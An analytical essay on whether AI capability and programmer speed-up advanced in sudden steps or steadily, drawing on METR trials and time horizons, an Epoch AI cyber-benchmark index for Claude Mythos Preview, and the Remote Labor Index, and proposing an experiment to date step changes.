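A simple calculation shows where such a line could come from. Suppose that giving an agent instructions and checking its work takes 30% of the time the task would take by hand. If the agent fails, the programmer does the whole task herself. Her average time ratio is then:

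time ratio = 0.3 + (1 − success rate) = 1.3 − success rate

At a 20% success rate the ratio is 1.1, so tasks take her 10% longer with the agent. At 30% she breaks even, and at 80% the ratio is 0.5, so she works twice as fast. The ratio falls in a straight line as the agent improves, but her best decision switches at 30% from never using the agent for such tasks to always using it.

METR's time horizons can stand in for the agent's improvement. Take a task that a project's maintainer does in two hours. METR's contractors needed at least five times as long as maintainers on the jobs it compared, so this would count as a ten-hour task at the least. With the success curve from the earlier worked example (b = 0.6), the results are:

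| Model | Time horizon | Success on the task | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 12% | 1.18 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 22% | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 35% | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 54% | 0.76 |

No row is far out of line with the others, but a maintainer who tried each model would have found AI a waste of time until November 2025 and worthwhile afterwards. (The first ratio nearly matches the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, but that is luck, because the 30% is invented.)

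The date of the change depends heavily on that 30%. If the figure were 10%, she would have gained slightly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and if it were 50%, she would have gained nothing until Opus 4.6. If programmers differ this much, they should cross the threshold at different times over a year or so. The agreement on December therefore needs another explanation, such as two strong models arriving in one month, the holidays, or people reading one another's posts. It may also be partly an illusion, since programmers who changed their habits in August or March had less reason to write about December.

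Long tasks add to the effect because an agent has to get many steps right. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, the chance of success is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the 20th power. Raising the per-step chance from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from 12% to 82%.

| Errors per 100 steps | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 2.5 | 60% |
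| 1.25 | 78% |

Although each row halves the error rate, someone who tries an agent at the top of the table and again at the bottom will think that a useless tool has become a good one. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which makes success less sensitive to any single step, but their ability to do this has also improved.

If progress consists of such crossings, people should keep reporting new ones. Willison counts three in twelve months. The first was the coding agents of November 2025. The second was Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which could solve most problems if he gave it a goal and the right tools. The third came in September and October, when new models became good at 3D modelling and at making games that were fun to play. He can't decide whether Claude Fable 5.2 is a fourth. Many such crossings could still add up to a fairly smooth rise, as with the consultants'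 jagged frontier.

### Mythos Preview and the exploitation of software flaws

The best evidence for a jump on a measured scale comes from computer security. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to it because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and called it a "step up" in a field where performance was already rising fast. In its trials, the institute had the model carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take professionals days.

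To measure the size of the step, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Most of them test whether a model can exploit a flaw, meaning that it turns a known weakness into a working attack. Scores on the index had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025, so the calculation is simpler than for time horizons:

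months ahead = (score − score the trend predicts) ÷ usual rise per month

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Newer, harder benchmarks separated the two models. Some sceptics had found them equally good, but they relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks that both models had nearly completed.

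Even the low end of the interval is ahead of the trend, which isn't true of Opus 4.6's time horizon. But the trend covers little more than a year, so it gives only a rough idea of how much an ordinary release differs from it. GPT-5.5 differed by three months, and no one called it a leap. The index also covers only one skill, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead at writing software or helping an office worker.

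A chart of serious software flaws shows a much sharper rise, but it is weaker evidence of a step change. At 21 large organisations, the number of such flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free model use to organisations willing to search their own code, so people were also looking much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw.

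Epoch AI concludes that the gain in finding flaws, for a given budget, is unclear. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, objects that the available benchmarks don't test what worried people most, the discovery of serious, previously unknown flaws in important software. He adds that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical effect. He is right, for the same reason that a steadily improving agent can suddenly become worth using. A benchmark trend therefore can't show whether such a jump has occurred.

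### The same results on different scales

Lewis's objection about scales applies even more to jumps than to bends. Opus 4.6 added about seven hours to Opus 4.5's time horizon of less than five. If every extra hour meant the same gain in ability, that step would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, the step was 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

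The Remote Labor Index is easier to interpret because its scores are shares of actual freelance jobs. The later scores come from Human Progress, which republished an update by the index's team, and from Anthropic.

| Best result | Share of projects | Rise in points | Rise in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, at launch | 2.5% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.2% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 16.1% | 11.9 | 1.9 |
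| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 25.2 | 1.4 |

The gaps between the dates are four or five months. Measured in percentage points, progress accelerates throughout, and the last rise is by far the largest. Measured in doublings, it jumps between February and June and then slows down. Both readings are valid, but percentage points matter more to a firm that pays for freelance work, because they measure how many more jobs it could hand over. Doublings are more useful for judging whether the models departed from an exponential trend.

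Even the jump in doublings may not reflect a step change in the models themselves. The index's team gave the newer models better supporting software than it gave earlier ones, so part of the rise may come from the software. Claude Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, scored 8.3%, which divides the jump into two nearly equal doublings.

### What METR's two trials could detect

None of these benchmarks measures uplift. For that, the only before-and-after comparison on programmers' own work comes from METR's two trials. In the first, the time ratio was 1.19, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. For the ten programmers who came back for the second, it was 0.82, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.09. Dividing one by the other gives the change:

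0.82 ÷ 1.19 = 0.69, or a fall of about 31%

On the logarithmic scale, the two estimates have standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.14. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squares, or about 0.16. The interval for the fall is then roughly 5% to 50%, which only just excludes the possibility of no change. The estimates aren't fully independent, because ten people took part in both trials, and the absence of the six who didn't return could also have affected the comparison.

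The true fall was probably larger because of the selection effects METR described. The same calculation gives a fall of 19% for the 47 new programmers, with an interval from 2% to 34%, but they were different people working on different projects.

So AI probably did become more helpful between the trials, but their results can't show whether it did so suddenly. Participants did most of the first trial's tasks in February and March 2025, and the second trial began that August. If the midpoints of the two trials were eight months apart, a steady fall of 4.5% a month would produce the whole change, and so would a single drop of 31% on any day between them.

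A third trial halfway between the other two would not reliably have shown whether the change was steady or a single drop. Its result should lie midway between theirs if improvement was steady, and match one of them if there was a single drop. These predictions differ by 0.19 on the logarithmic scale. If all three trials were as precise as the first, the standard error of the comparison would be about 0.10, and the trials would detect the drop only about half the time and smaller steps less often.

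The trials provide even less evidence about December. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* attributes the repeat trial's problems to the threshold that Karpathy described, after which programmers would no longer work without AI. But METR had begun the trial four months before December, so this reluctance had probably started to spread before Opus 4.5 came out.

### How errors can hide a step or invent one

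People's misjudgment of their own speed can hide a real step change or create the appearance of one. In the 2025 trial, programmers believed that their time ratio was 0.80 when it was actually 1.19. If a new model then brought the true ratio down to 0.80, their time per task would fall by a third, but a survey would show no change if they kept giving the same answer.

Beliefs can also change when speed doesn't. A programmer who reads that agents have started to work may try them on harder tasks, remember the successes, and report that she is twice as fast as last month. How people feel about a release also depends on what they expected. In *GPT-5*, Peter Wildeford remembers the first demonstration of o3, in December 2024, as a shock because its results were far better than anyone had predicted. By the time OpenAI released the model the following year, people had adjusted, and it was underwhelming.

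That delay also makes any step harder to date. A chart would place o3 in 2025 by release date but in 2024 by first demonstration. If a company holds back a model for six months while its next ones improve steadily, the public sees no progress for half a year and then a sudden jump. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, became unavailable after three days when the US government placed it under export controls, and returned on July 1, so any rise in programmers' output that July would partly reflect the timing of a government decision.

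Late measurement creates apparent steps in much the same way, because everything that happened between two measurements seems to have happened at once. The rise in recorded software flaws may be an extreme case, in which people paid for a thorough search only once Mythos Preview existed. Infrequent measurement can also hide a step, because a sharp rise followed by a year of little change averages out to ordinary growth.

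### An experiment that could date a step

To find out when a step change happened, researchers would have to give people the same tasks each time a new model came out. METR's pilot of November 2026 made this basic comparison between two models and found a 1.8-fold speed-up from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5. METR calls the result an unpolished note, and it can't show a step change on its own, because the models came out about four months apart and nobody knows the usual gain over four months. If every such pair of models differed by a factor of 1.8, progress would be fast but steady.

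Repeating the comparison at each release would show the usual speed-up per release. Multiplying the successive speed-ups would give the total speed-up since the start. A step change would appear as one speed-up well above the rest.

Suppose that releases usually make people 1.2 times as fast and that each comparison has a standard error of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. Chance alone could produce measured speedups between about 0.9 and 1.6 times. A release that truly made people 1.8 times as fast would usually stand out, but one that made them 1.4 times as fast usually would not. To detect the smaller step, researchers would need to roughly halve the standard error, which takes about four times as many people.

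Participants will also get better at using AI over the years. Comparing two models on the same day removes most of this problem, since practice helps both groups. Researchers could also keep one early model in every round. If people using that model got faster between rounds, the gain would have to come from the people or the supporting software. This works only if companies keep old models available and the tasks stay secret, so that new models can't learn them in training.

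A study would need several tasks, some scored automatically and some that only a person can judge, because a new model may reach the threshold on one kind of work but not on another. The tasks should also be hard enough that no group finishes them all early. If one did, researchers couldn't measure how much better its model is.

Finally, researchers could give different groups of people an old or new model in old or new agent software. Claude Code was nine months old when Opus 4.5 was released, and Willison had not relied on it every day until then. A trial of these four combinations could have shown whether the improvement came from the model, the software, or the two together.
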